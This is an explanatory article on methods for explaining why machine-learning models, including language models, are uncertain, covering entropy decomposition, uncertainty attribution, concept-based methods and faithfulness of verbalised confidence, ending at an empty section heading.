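# Explaining in words why a machine-learning model is uncertain

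## What a model's uncertainty is and what explaining it would mean

A machine-learning model turns an input into a prediction, such as a label for a photograph or an answer to a typed question. Many models can also output an estimate of how likely that prediction is to be right, usually as a percentage. An uncertainty explanation is a statement of why the model is uncertain about a prediction, whereas the percentage only indicates how uncertain it is. Statisticians studied these percentages long before deep learning, but research on explaining the uncertainty is only a few years old.

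Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out. The chatbot answers with a date in November 2001 and adds that it is 70% sure. It may be unsure because films open on different dates in different countries, in which case naming a country would remove the doubt. It may also be unsure because of a gap in its training, in which case naming a country would not help and the user should look the date up. The user can't tell from the 70% figure whether to name a country or look the date up.

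Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same question to illustrate requests that leave out something the answer depends on. They cite a count in which 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, had such ambiguities. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, observe that the two kinds of doubt call for different actions: a clarifying question for an ambiguous request, and a search or a handover for a missing fact. A method that combines both into one number cannot identify which action to take. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same criticism of automated fact-checking.

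### The predictive distribution and its entropy

For an input $x$, a classifier gives each possible output $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$, and these probabilities add up to 1. Together they form the predictive distribution. Predictive entropy condenses it into a single number for how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. If one answer has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a 70/30 split between two answers gives about 0.88 bits. Swapping the probabilities of the two answers leaves the entropy unchanged, so a reader can't tell from the entropy which answers are likely, or why.

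### Splitting the total in two

Explaining why a model is uncertain usually starts with sorting the uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input or task. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I saw the person with the telescope", which leaves open who has the telescope, however good the reader. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or knowledge could reduce it. A model trained mostly on English has a lot of it when it processes a language with few written sources. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, pass on a comparison from weather forecasting. One forecaster has ample data and is sure that the chance of rain is 50%, which is roughly aleatoric uncertainty. Another puts the chance at 20% but has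 so little data that the figure itself is in doubt, which is roughly epistemic uncertainty.

To measure the two kinds separately, researchers need more than one model. In practice they often train an ensemble, meaning several networks for the same task, and compare the outputs. Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, worked out such a split for Bayesian neural networks, which hold a range of plausible parameter values instead of one fixed set. For an ensemble of $M$ models with distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, it reads:

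$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The remainder, called mutual information, measures how much the models disagree.

Two ensembles, each with two models, answer the same yes/no question. In the first, the undecided pair, both models give "yes" a probability of 0.5. In the second, the contradictory pair, one model gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.

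| | Probability of "yes", model 1 | Probability of "yes", model 2 | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Contradictory pair | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Averaging gives 50% in both rows, so both totals are 1 bit, and a user who saw only the average could not tell the two pairs apart. Yet the right explanations differ. For the undecided pair, nothing in the input favours either answer, and a sharper photograph or a fuller question might help. For the contradictory pair, training has not ruled out either of two incompatible rules, each with a definite answer, and evidence that tells the rules apart would help. Real ensembles mostly fall in between. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the total is again 1 bit, of which about 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

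The arithmetic is sound, but reading the two parts as "noise" and "ignorance" is more doubtful. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare the contradictory pair with a learner that treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the textbook picture of knowing nothing. That learner also has a total of 1 bit, but its epistemic part is only about 0.28 bits, less than that of a learner that has ruled out all but two hypotheses. Other definitions reverse the order. Kirchhof and colleagues show that if epistemic uncertainty means the number of models that remain possible, the contradictory pair has almost none of it. The second row in the table can therefore be safely reported as "the models disagree", while "the model lacks knowledge" assumes one of the competing definitions.

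The advice to collect more data is even less reliable, because more data can leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. Inputs come in two types, and every training example is of the first type, where the labels are coin flips. Labels for the second type all equal one hidden bit. The uncertainty about a second-type input's label is 1 bit, all of it epistemic, since knowing the hidden bit would remove it. A million more examples of the first type would leave it at exactly 1 bit, while a single example of the second type would eliminate it. It would therefore be correct to explain that the model has not learned the label, but wrong to recommend training it on more of the same data. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty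 stays positive, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they have learned the answer.

In practice, the two parts can also be hard to estimate separately. Kirchhof and colleagues report experiments, with methods from ensembles to Gaussian processes, in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so inputs that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. A program that turned the two scores into a sentence would have little basis for choosing between "this is ambiguous" and "this is unfamiliar".

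### What repeated sampling shows about a language model

A language model, such as a chatbot, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a new probability distribution over the next token, rather than over a fixed list of labels. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason why methods for classifiers do not carry over directly, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Another problem is that the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but entropy computed over strings would count the differences in wording as uncertainty about the answer.

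Researchers therefore ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compare the answers by meaning. The answer distribution is the range of answers and their frequencies. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the question "What is the main city of France?" Most sampled answers name Paris, and some name Toulouse or Marseille. "Paris, 75%" gives the leading answer and its share but omits the other two cities.

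One can also score a single answer against the samples. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the intrinsic confidence of a model $M$ in an answer $A$ as

$$\text{conf}_M(A) = \frac{k - c}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of fresh answers sampled for the same question and $c$ is how many of them conflict with $A$. They used $k = 20$. If the answer gives 1961 as Barack Obama's birth year, a sample reading "August 4, 1961" agrees with it and one reading "1962" contradicts it. Six contradictions in twenty make the confidence 0.7. A second language model, Gemini Ultra, did the comparing, and on 100 examples its scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' own labels. Twenty samples are not many, though. For a model that contradicts itself 30% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of about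 ten percentage points.

These methods measure how consistently the model repeats itself, but not why its answers vary. The aleatoric/epistemic split is only of limited help in finding the reason. A deployed language model is normally one network with one set of parameters, and for an ensemble of one, the formula's remainder is always zero. As Lin and colleagues point out, all the uncertainty then counts as noise, including any that stems from missing knowledge. Researchers can build substitutes for an ensemble, such as by training several small sets of add-on weights. But conversation also blurs the definitions. The ambiguity created by the missing country in the Harry Potter question is irreducible if the chatbot must answer at once, but reducible if it can ask which country is meant. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that in a dialogue the label becomes partly a matter of choice, though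 they keep both terms as shorthand for what a method is meant to do. Researchers have since drawn up more detailed lists of the sources of uncertainty in language models.

### Right about the world, or right about the model

Any statement of confidence invites two checks, one against the facts and one against the model.

Calibration is the check against the facts. A confidence score $c$ is calibrated if, among all answers that carry confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

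$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example of a poorly calibrated model. EF-8B, a language model for forecasting, was right 70% of the time when its stated probability was 0.93, and 44% of the time when it was 0.75. Even good calibration is a modest achievement, because it is a property of a whole batch of answers. A model that is right on 60% of questions and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell from that number which answers to distrust.

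A model's statement of confidence is faithful if it matches the model's intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong birth year in twenty samples out of twenty and states that it is certain. Its intrinsic confidence is 1, so the statement is faithful even though the answer is false. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. A model that attaches "60%" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is calibrated but unfaithful, because it uses the same figure whether its samples agree or scatter. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the phrase "faithful calibration" for agreement between expressed and intrinsic confidence, which involves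 no check against the facts.

To train a model to be calibrated, developers need to know which of its answers are correct, but to make its statements faithful they need only samples of its own answers. This is why Eikema and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, could leave correctness to the underlying model. Faithfulness is therefore easier to train, but a user who wants to know whether a date is right also needs calibration.

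Faithfulness is a stronger demand for reasons, because the explanation has to reflect what actually produced the uncertainty. Plausibility is how well an explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. For example, the chatbot might explain its 70% by writing that release dates vary between countries, which almost anyone would accept. But if we add "in the United Kingdom" to the question, sample again, and the answers scatter as widely as before, the country had little to do with the uncertainty, and the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Language models can easily make this mistake because their training text is full of sensible-sounding reasons for doubt. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that models may copy alternatives from similar cases in the training data, and Yona and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that models may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever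 a rare name appears.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Kirchhof and colleagues want chatbots to go beyond an overall level of uncertainty and state the competing answers, the reason for the doubt and what could reduce it. For the film question, the four statements might read:

- How unsure: "I am 70% sure."
- Between which answers: "It was either November or December 2001."
- Why: "Release dates differ between countries, and the question does not name one."
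- What would settle it: "Tell me the country."

None of these statements follows from the one before. The same 70% is compatible with any set of rival answers. "November or December" could come from a missing country or from a muddled record of one country's date. Even a correct reason may not determine the remedy. In Young's construction, the model lacks knowledge but more of the usual data doesn't help, and a user may not have the detail that a chatbot asks for. Only the third statement is an uncertainty explanation in the strict sense, though many methods described as uncertainty explanations provide the second. Sometimes the first is enough. For a program that has to decide whether to pass a case to a human, a calibrated number and a threshold work better than a paragraph.

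An uncertainty explanation accounts for the model's doubt, which can be very different from explaining its prediction. Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) show this in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* with a photograph of a white wolf that an image classifier labelled a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog. Their explanation of the label pointed to a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while their explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs. Other researchers study how uncertain an explanation itself is. If a method highlights one part of a photograph on its first run and a different part on its second, the explanation is unstable, even if the model is entirely sure of its label.

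## Finding the features and concepts that make a model uncertain

Most methods for explaining a model's uncertainty produce scores rather than text. Each score measures how much one part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry in a patient's record, adds to the uncertainty. Researchers call this uncertainty attribution. It adapts feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input by their contribution to the prediction. A verbal explanation can then name the highest-scoring parts, but it will be wrong if the scores are wrong.

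### Dividing the entropy among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In machine learning, the players are the input's features and the payoff is usually the model's prediction. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses the prediction's entropy as the payoff instead. To show why this is needed, the paper describes an outcome whose average depends on one feature, X, and whose spread depends on another, Z. Ordinary Shapley values give X all the credit, although anyone deciding how far to trust the prediction needs to know Z.

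Take an input $x$ with $d$ features, and let $S$ be a subset of them. The payoff $v(S)$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions when the features in $S$ keep the values they have in $x$ and the others vary as they do in the data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X)\;\big|\;X_S = x_S\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $j$ is the average change in $v$ when $j$ joins a subset:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

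The fraction weights the subsets so that every order in which the features could be added counts equally. The values add up to the entropy for this input minus the average entropy over all inputs. A positive value means the feature makes the model more uncertain than usual.

As an example, take a spam filter with two yes/no features, and suppose that the four possible kinds of email are equally common.

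| Sender | Link in the email | Probability of spam | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | No | 0 | 0 bits |
| Known | Yes | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Unknown | No | 0 | 0 bits |
| Unknown | Yes | 0.89 | 0.5 bits |

For an email with a link from a known sender, the entropy is 1 bit. The average over all emails is 0.375 bits, so the difference to divide between the two features is 0.625 bits. Fixing the sender first raises the average entropy from 0.375 to 0.5, and fixing the link then raises it to 1. In the other order, the link raises it from 0.375 to 0.75 and the sender adds the remaining 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, the link contributes about 0.44 bits and the sender about 0.19, so the link is the main source of doubt. These figures don't show why a link from a known sender should be doubtful. Perhaps spammers often take over people's accounts.

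Watson and colleagues tried the method on film reviews and handwritten digits. In one review that a classifier was unsure about, the scores highlighted the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". In an image of an 8, they highlighted its odd angle and small bottom loop. The researchers judged these examples by eye. To test the method against known answers, they also generated data in which five of ten features set an outcome's average and the other five set its spread. In a model of the spread, the features that affected only the average had Shapley values clustered around zero, as they should.

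With 40 features, calculating each value exactly requires considering more than 500 billion subsets, so programs usually sample them. The programs also have to fill in values for the features outside $S$. Watson and colleagues let the user choose the technique for this because none works best in every case.

A single entropy is also too coarse when a model produces several linked outputs, such as a temperature for each hour of the day. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, define three payoffs for an ordered series of outputs $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$:

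- Marginal: the entropy of each output on its own, $H(Y_t \mid x)$.
- Sequential: the entropy of each output once the earlier ones are known, $H(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, x)$.
- Joint: the entropy of the whole series, $H(Y_1, \dots, Y_T \mid x)$.

Each feature's sequential Shapley values add up to its joint Shapley value. The sum of its marginal values minus its joint value gives the feature's effect on the dependence between outputs.

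A feature can affect only the dependence between a model's outputs. Suppose one input to a weather model affects only how strongly the temperatures at noon and 1 p.m. are correlated. If it raises their correlation from 0 to 0.92, each temperature is as uncertain as before, but the joint entropy falls by about 1.35 bits (for normally distributed forecasts). An analysis of each hour separately would give this input a score of zero. Koenen and colleagues reproduced this failure in a simulation. They also applied the method to a model of daily bicycle rentals. On one weekend day, the 6 a.m. temperature lowered the uncertainty of the whole day's forecast while making the rentals in different two-hour blocks much more dependent on one another.

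Language models also produce ordered outputs, one token after another, but Koenen and colleagues experimented only on numerical data. Even on these data, the entropies were hard to estimate. Two ways of estimating them from samples gave substantially different results for Chronos, a large pre-trained forecasting model.

### Words that pull against the label

For text classifiers, a simpler method needs no entropy. Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, started from ordinary explanations of a predicted label and looked at the words with negative scores. In the simplest version, the score of word $i$ is

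$$S_i = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $f_{\hat y}(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label for the full text and $f_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability after deleting the word. If $S_i$ is negative, deleting the word makes the model surer. Chen and colleagues call such words "uncertain words".

They tested two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, toxic comments and US senators' tweets. For one review, the model predicted "positive" with 69% confidence. Deleting "dreadful" and "hard" raised the confidence to 93%. Across the reviews, words that supported one label were often uncertain words for the other, so "great" could lower the confidence in a negative label. Negations such as "not" and "no" were prominent among the uncertain words but not among the words that supported a label.

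Paid online raters then guessed whether deleting the uncertain words would raise the model's confidence. They were right 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, dataset and scoring method. In nine of twelve comparisons, they did better at this than at guessing the model's predicted label from the words that supported it. But the two tasks are not equally hard. The researchers had picked the uncertain words because they lowered confidence, so a rater who always answered "yes" would probably have done well.

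The rise from 69% to 93% also doesn't show that the label is right. A review that contains both praise and complaints is ambiguous, and deleting the complaints raises the model's confidence by removing evidence. The uncertain words show only which parts of the review fit poorly with the model's label.

### Realistic changes that would make the model surer

Using gradients takes less computation than deleting features one by one. The derivative $\partial H / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the entropy changes with a tiny change in feature $i$, and a program can compute it for all the features at once. Features with large derivatives count as sources of uncertainty. However, the change that reduces a network's entropy fastest may produce an input that makes no sense. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, changed an image of a digit in the direction that the gradient indicated.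 This produced a noisy-looking image with low entropy, from which a person could learn little about the original digit.

Their alternative, the counterfactual latent method, looks for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the model surer. (A later method for language models shares the acronym in the title.) Antorán Cabiscol (2019) developed it in a master's thesis, *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, with loan applications as a running example. An applicant may want to know how to get approved with high confidence, not only how to get approved. The change has to be realistic because it would be useless to tell them that the model would be sure if their age were −10.

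To keep the changes realistic, the method uses a second network, a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an input into a short code $z$, and its decoder $\mu(z)$ turns a code back into an input. Because the decoder has learned from real examples, its outputs tend to resemble them. The search begins with the code of the original input $x_0$ and adjusts it step by step to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\big(y \mid \mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z),\, x_0\big)$$

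The first term is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded input, and the second is the distance between that input and the original. The explanation is the difference between the original and the final input. For an ambiguous digit, it might be a correction to its lower part. For tabular data, it is a short list of entries with their old and new values.

Antorán and colleagues tested the method on machine-learning graduate students, using records from law-school admissions and from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Each question showed a record that the model was uncertain about and a similar one that it was certain about. The students then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third record. Four groups of ten students answered 18 questions each, and the groups differed only in where the certain record came from.

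| Source of the certain record | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual latent method | 82.2% |
| Chosen by other people | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| Gradient method | 52.8% |

The counterfactual latent method had a large advantage, and the gradient method did worse than random choice. This is good evidence that the students learned something from the realistic changes about when the model is uncertain. But they did not have to give a reason for the uncertainty, so the study does not show whether they understood it.

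The method depends heavily on the autoencoder. If the autoencoder has too little capacity, it smooths away unusual details of the input, and the explanation then includes changes that have nothing to do with the classifier's uncertainty. Several different changes may also each be enough to make the model sure. *Diverse and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* reports that an earlier technique for collecting such alternatives returned many near-duplicates, and proposes sets of distinct changes.

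### Disagreement within an ensemble

Second-order methods use the disagreement between the members of an ensemble. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Bley and colleagues. It computes an ordinary feature attribution for each member's prediction, then uses the variance of a feature's scores across the members as that feature's uncertainty score. For example, five networks might all give a patient's age a score of 0.3, while their scores for blood pressure range from −0.4 to 0.5. The method would then attribute the uncertainty to blood pressure and none of it to age. The calculation is valid only for some attribution methods. It fails for those that rely on random sampling, because their scores vary even when the networks agree.

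Schiller and colleagues compared combinations of uncertainty estimates and attribution methods on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, and found low agreement between methods. Gradient-based attributions were more repeatable than those based on altering the input, and they responded more reliably when the researchers increased the epistemic uncertainty.

Earlier studies mostly relied on one kind of test, which removes or blurs the highest-scoring features and measures how far the uncertainty falls. Schiller and colleagues used eight metrics and concluded that none is enough on its own. A developer who turns one method's top feature into a sentence should therefore check whether another method would produce a different sentence.

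### From pixels to concepts

A heat map marks a region of a photograph but does not show what the network detected there. Roberts and colleagues, who studied the white wolf labelled as a Samoyed, therefore looked for concepts, which are visual patterns that recur across many images. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the uncertainty for every image. They run the classifier repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and compute the entropy of the average prediction.
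2. Split the images into a certain and an uncertain group. They fit two bell curves to the entropy values, which gives each image a probability of belonging to the uncertain group.
3. Extract concepts from each group. They cut the images into patches, pass the patches through a pre-trained network and collect its activations in a matrix $A$ without negative entries. They then approximate it as a product, $A \approx WV^\top$, again without negative entries. $V$ contains the concepts, and $W$ records how strongly each patch expresses each concept.
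4. Rank the concepts. They vary the strength of each one and measure how much of the resulting variation in the group probability it accounts for, including its interactions with other concepts. This measure is called a total Sobol index.

Ranking the concepts for one image explains the model's uncertainty about that image. Averaging the ranks over a group of images gives an overview of a whole dataset, which scores for single pixels cannot provide. The classifier had learned only ten dog breeds, so it had no correct label for the wolf. The factorisation produced only lists of numbers, and someone had to look at the matching patches to recognise the wolf's head, fur and legs.

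Roberts and colleagues also used the concepts to separate two causes of uncertainty. They added 150 photographs of things the classifier had never seen to 1,000 photographs of dogs, and distorted a tenth of the dog photographs with blur or other noise. Both kinds of photograph can make a classifier uncertain, but only the unfamiliar ones are worth using for further training, so the task was to filter out the distorted ones. The researchers scored each method by the area under a curve (AUC) that plots the share of useful images among those kept, where higher is better.

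Filtering by how strongly the noise concepts were present had an average AUC of 88.4 over six kinds of distortion and 20 runs, compared with 79.9 for filtering by total entropy. Filtering by the aleatoric or epistemic part alone did no better than the total, at 79.9 and 78.5. Concepts thus helped to make a distinction that the standard split of uncertainty did not capture. The comparison somewhat favours concepts, though, because the concept method used extra information about noise and the entropy scores did not. A person would have to pick out which concepts represent noise, and the experiment replaced that person with a small classifier trained to recognise noisy patches.

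Concepts can be hard to name, as an experiment with text shows. A BERT model predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and concept 6 was the most important concept among its uncertain predictions of "physician". The passages that expressed it most strongly contained female pronouns, but also "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist". The researchers settled on the name "gender" after checking the concept against the dataset's gender labels. Its correlation with them was 0.3, the highest of any concept but too weak for "gender" to describe concept 6 fully.

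### A test with medical experts

In medicine, a feature that causes uncertainty may be something a doctor can measure again or ask about. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, designed a method called egRUE for this setting. Their network compresses a patient's record and makes a diagnosis from the compressed version. A decoder also tries to rebuild the record from it. Records unlike the training data tend to come out badly, so a large error suggests an unreliable diagnosis. The uncertainty is the sum of the errors for the individual features, weighted by their importance to the diagnosis:

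$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,\lvert x_j - \hat x_j\rvert$$

Here $\hat x_j$ is the rebuilt value of feature $j$, and $\omega_j$ is the feature's share of the total attribution for the diagnosis. Each term in the sum is that feature's contribution to the uncertainty, so explaining the uncertainty requires no second calculation. But the contributions explain this measure of uncertainty, which differs from predictive entropy.

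Wang and colleagues tested egRUE on four healthcare datasets. The table gives the AUROC for detecting misdiagnoses, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Records or images | AUROC of egRUE |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, Singapore | 17,464 | 0.835 |
| Colorectal cancer, Singapore | 20,689 | 0.812 |
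| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 0.786 |
| Blood cells | 17,092 | 0.930 |

No competing method did better on this measure. On colorectal cancer, however, plain predictive entropy also reached 0.812, and it correlated more closely with the size of the model's errors (0.70 against 0.60).

To find out whether the explanations help doctors, Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts nine questions each about images of blood cells. Three of the model's predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw which parts of the image contributed to the uncertainty, and said whether this changed their confidence in the prediction.

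When the experts saw only the score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, the expert became more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. An accurate account of what is doubtful can evidently make a model seem more competent than it is. The study had five participants, no significance test and no comparison group, so it is best treated as a pilot.

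### From a location to a reason

Wang and colleagues also describe a 71-year-old man whom a screening model wrongly classified as having lung cancer. The overall uncertainty was 0.916, of which the feature "Smoker: yes" contributed 0.48. An oncologist explained that a yes/no answer is too crude and that "we must know how much he smokes". This is a good uncertainty explanation because it identifies a cause and what could be done about it, but it came from the oncologist rather than the feature's score. The 0.48 could also have resulted from a shortage of elderly smokers with good diets in the training data, in which case the developers should collect more records, or from a mistake in the man's own record, in which case someone should correct it.

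The other methods also leave a person to work out why a feature makes the model uncertain. The entropy scores identify the link in an email, the uncertain words include "dreadful", and the concept method returns a number and some patches. Later methods partly address this by naming concepts with text or by extracting the passages in a document that conflict.

Applying attribution to large language models raises further problems, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes in the context of explaining predictions. A classifier has one output to explain, but a chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens, so a researcher must choose to explain single tokens, the whole sequence or the answer's correctness. The researcher must also choose the features, which could be tokens, sentences, whole documents or examples in the prompt. Methods that run the model many times also need a great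 deal of computation for the largest models.

Even an accurate attribution that takes little compute would miss some reasons for uncertainty, because it can only score what is in the input. For example, a chatbot may be unsure about the release date of the first Harry Potter film because the user didn't name a country. An attribution might highlight "release" or "film", but the reader would have to notice that the country is missing.

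## Stating how uncertain a model is, in numbers and in hedges

A language model can express its uncertainty in words, without a person to interpret a score. It can add a number, as in "I am 80% sure", or a hedge, a word or phrase such as "I think" or "probably" that weakens a claim. Both are forms of verbalised confidence, a degree of certainty that a model states in its own output. By default, chatbots have tended to express little doubt. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

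### Where the words come from

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to prompt it for an answer followed by a line such as "Confidence: 0.78". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several refinements. One is to have the model write out its reasoning before it gives the number. Another is to have it list several candidate answers with a probability for each, which can reduce overconfidence because the model has to consider alternatives to its first answer. One version adds the option "None of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1.

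Alternatively, a separate program can compute a score and convert it into a phrase. It might sample twenty answers, calculate an intrinsic confidence of 0.7, and look up that score in a table to get "probably".

Developers can also train the model to state its confidence appropriately. They compute a confidence score for each of thousands of training questions, add the matching number or phrase to the answers and train the model on the result. Or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different statements and training reinforces those that earn a higher reward. Either way, the trained model needs no repeated sampling when someone uses it. But prompting is much more common. Of the 53 publications Ulmer and colleagues reviewed, 78% relied on it. Most asked for numbers, and only 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer.

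A program can use a table to convert a score of 0.7 into the word "probably". If the word misleads, a developer can check the score and the table separately. When a prompted model writes "I am 80% sure", it produces the estimate as it writes, and there may be no computed 0.8 behind it. The model produces the "80" like any other token, so the figure can depend on which numbers are common in similar text. A model trained to state its confidence also produces the estimate as it writes, but its developers at least have a computed target to compare it with.

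Ulmer and colleagues found signs that context affects these statements. They asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. The calibration of the answers varied drastically between settings, and the models almost always expressed some uncertainty when the listener was a monarch. The listener's rank has no bearing on a trivia answer, so the models must have learned habits of speech along with facts. Training on human preferences can also add a bias. Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that reward models, which predict how people will rate a response, give higher scores to plain statements than to hedged ones.

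### Scoring the match between words and confidence

To check whether a hedge is faithful, researchers have to put a number on it. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of an assertion $A$ in a response $R$ to a question $Q$ as the probability that a reader would give to $A$ from the wording alone:

$$\text{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

In practice, a second language model estimates this probability. The researchers compared its estimates with a survey of how people interpret hedges and found broad agreement. The faithfulness of a response is then 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence over its $n$ assertions:

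$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}_M(A_i)\big|$$

Suppose a response states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, then gives his birth year as 1961, hedged with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Suppose also that the two assertions have a decisiveness of 1 and 0.5. If all twenty fresh samples agree that he is a politician and six contradict the year, the intrinsic confidences are 1 and 0.7. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1, so the faithfulness is 0.9. Without the hedge, the second gap would be 0.3 and the faithfulness 0.85. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If all twenty samples gave 1961, the hedged response would have a faithfulness of 0.75.

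Averaging faithfulness over many responses would give a high score to a model that rarely contradicts itself, even if it never expresses uncertainty. For example, a model that never hedges and has a mean intrinsic confidence of 0.8 would also have an average faithfulness of 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin and give every bin equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG.

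They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two collections of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra got on questions about obscure people and things. With the same instructions, it scored only 0.59 on real Google queries. In a 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues still put the typical range for leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, but they took no new measurements. They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence.

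That description fits a model that is always decisive, but other models that ignore their own confidence can score higher. If a model's wording always has the same decisiveness $d$, its cMFG follows from the definition:

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

| What the model states | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Full certainty about every answer | 0.50 |
| "80% sure" about every answer | 0.66 |
| "50% sure" about every answer | 0.75 |
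| Its intrinsic confidence in each answer | 1.00 |

A model that attached "50% sure" to everything would outscore every model in the 2024 experiments, but its statements would be useless. A rise in score from 0.5 to 0.7 could come from slightly more cautious wording in every answer. A better test is whether a model words its answers more decisively when it is more confident. In 2024, Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of their best results and found only a weak correlation.

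### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

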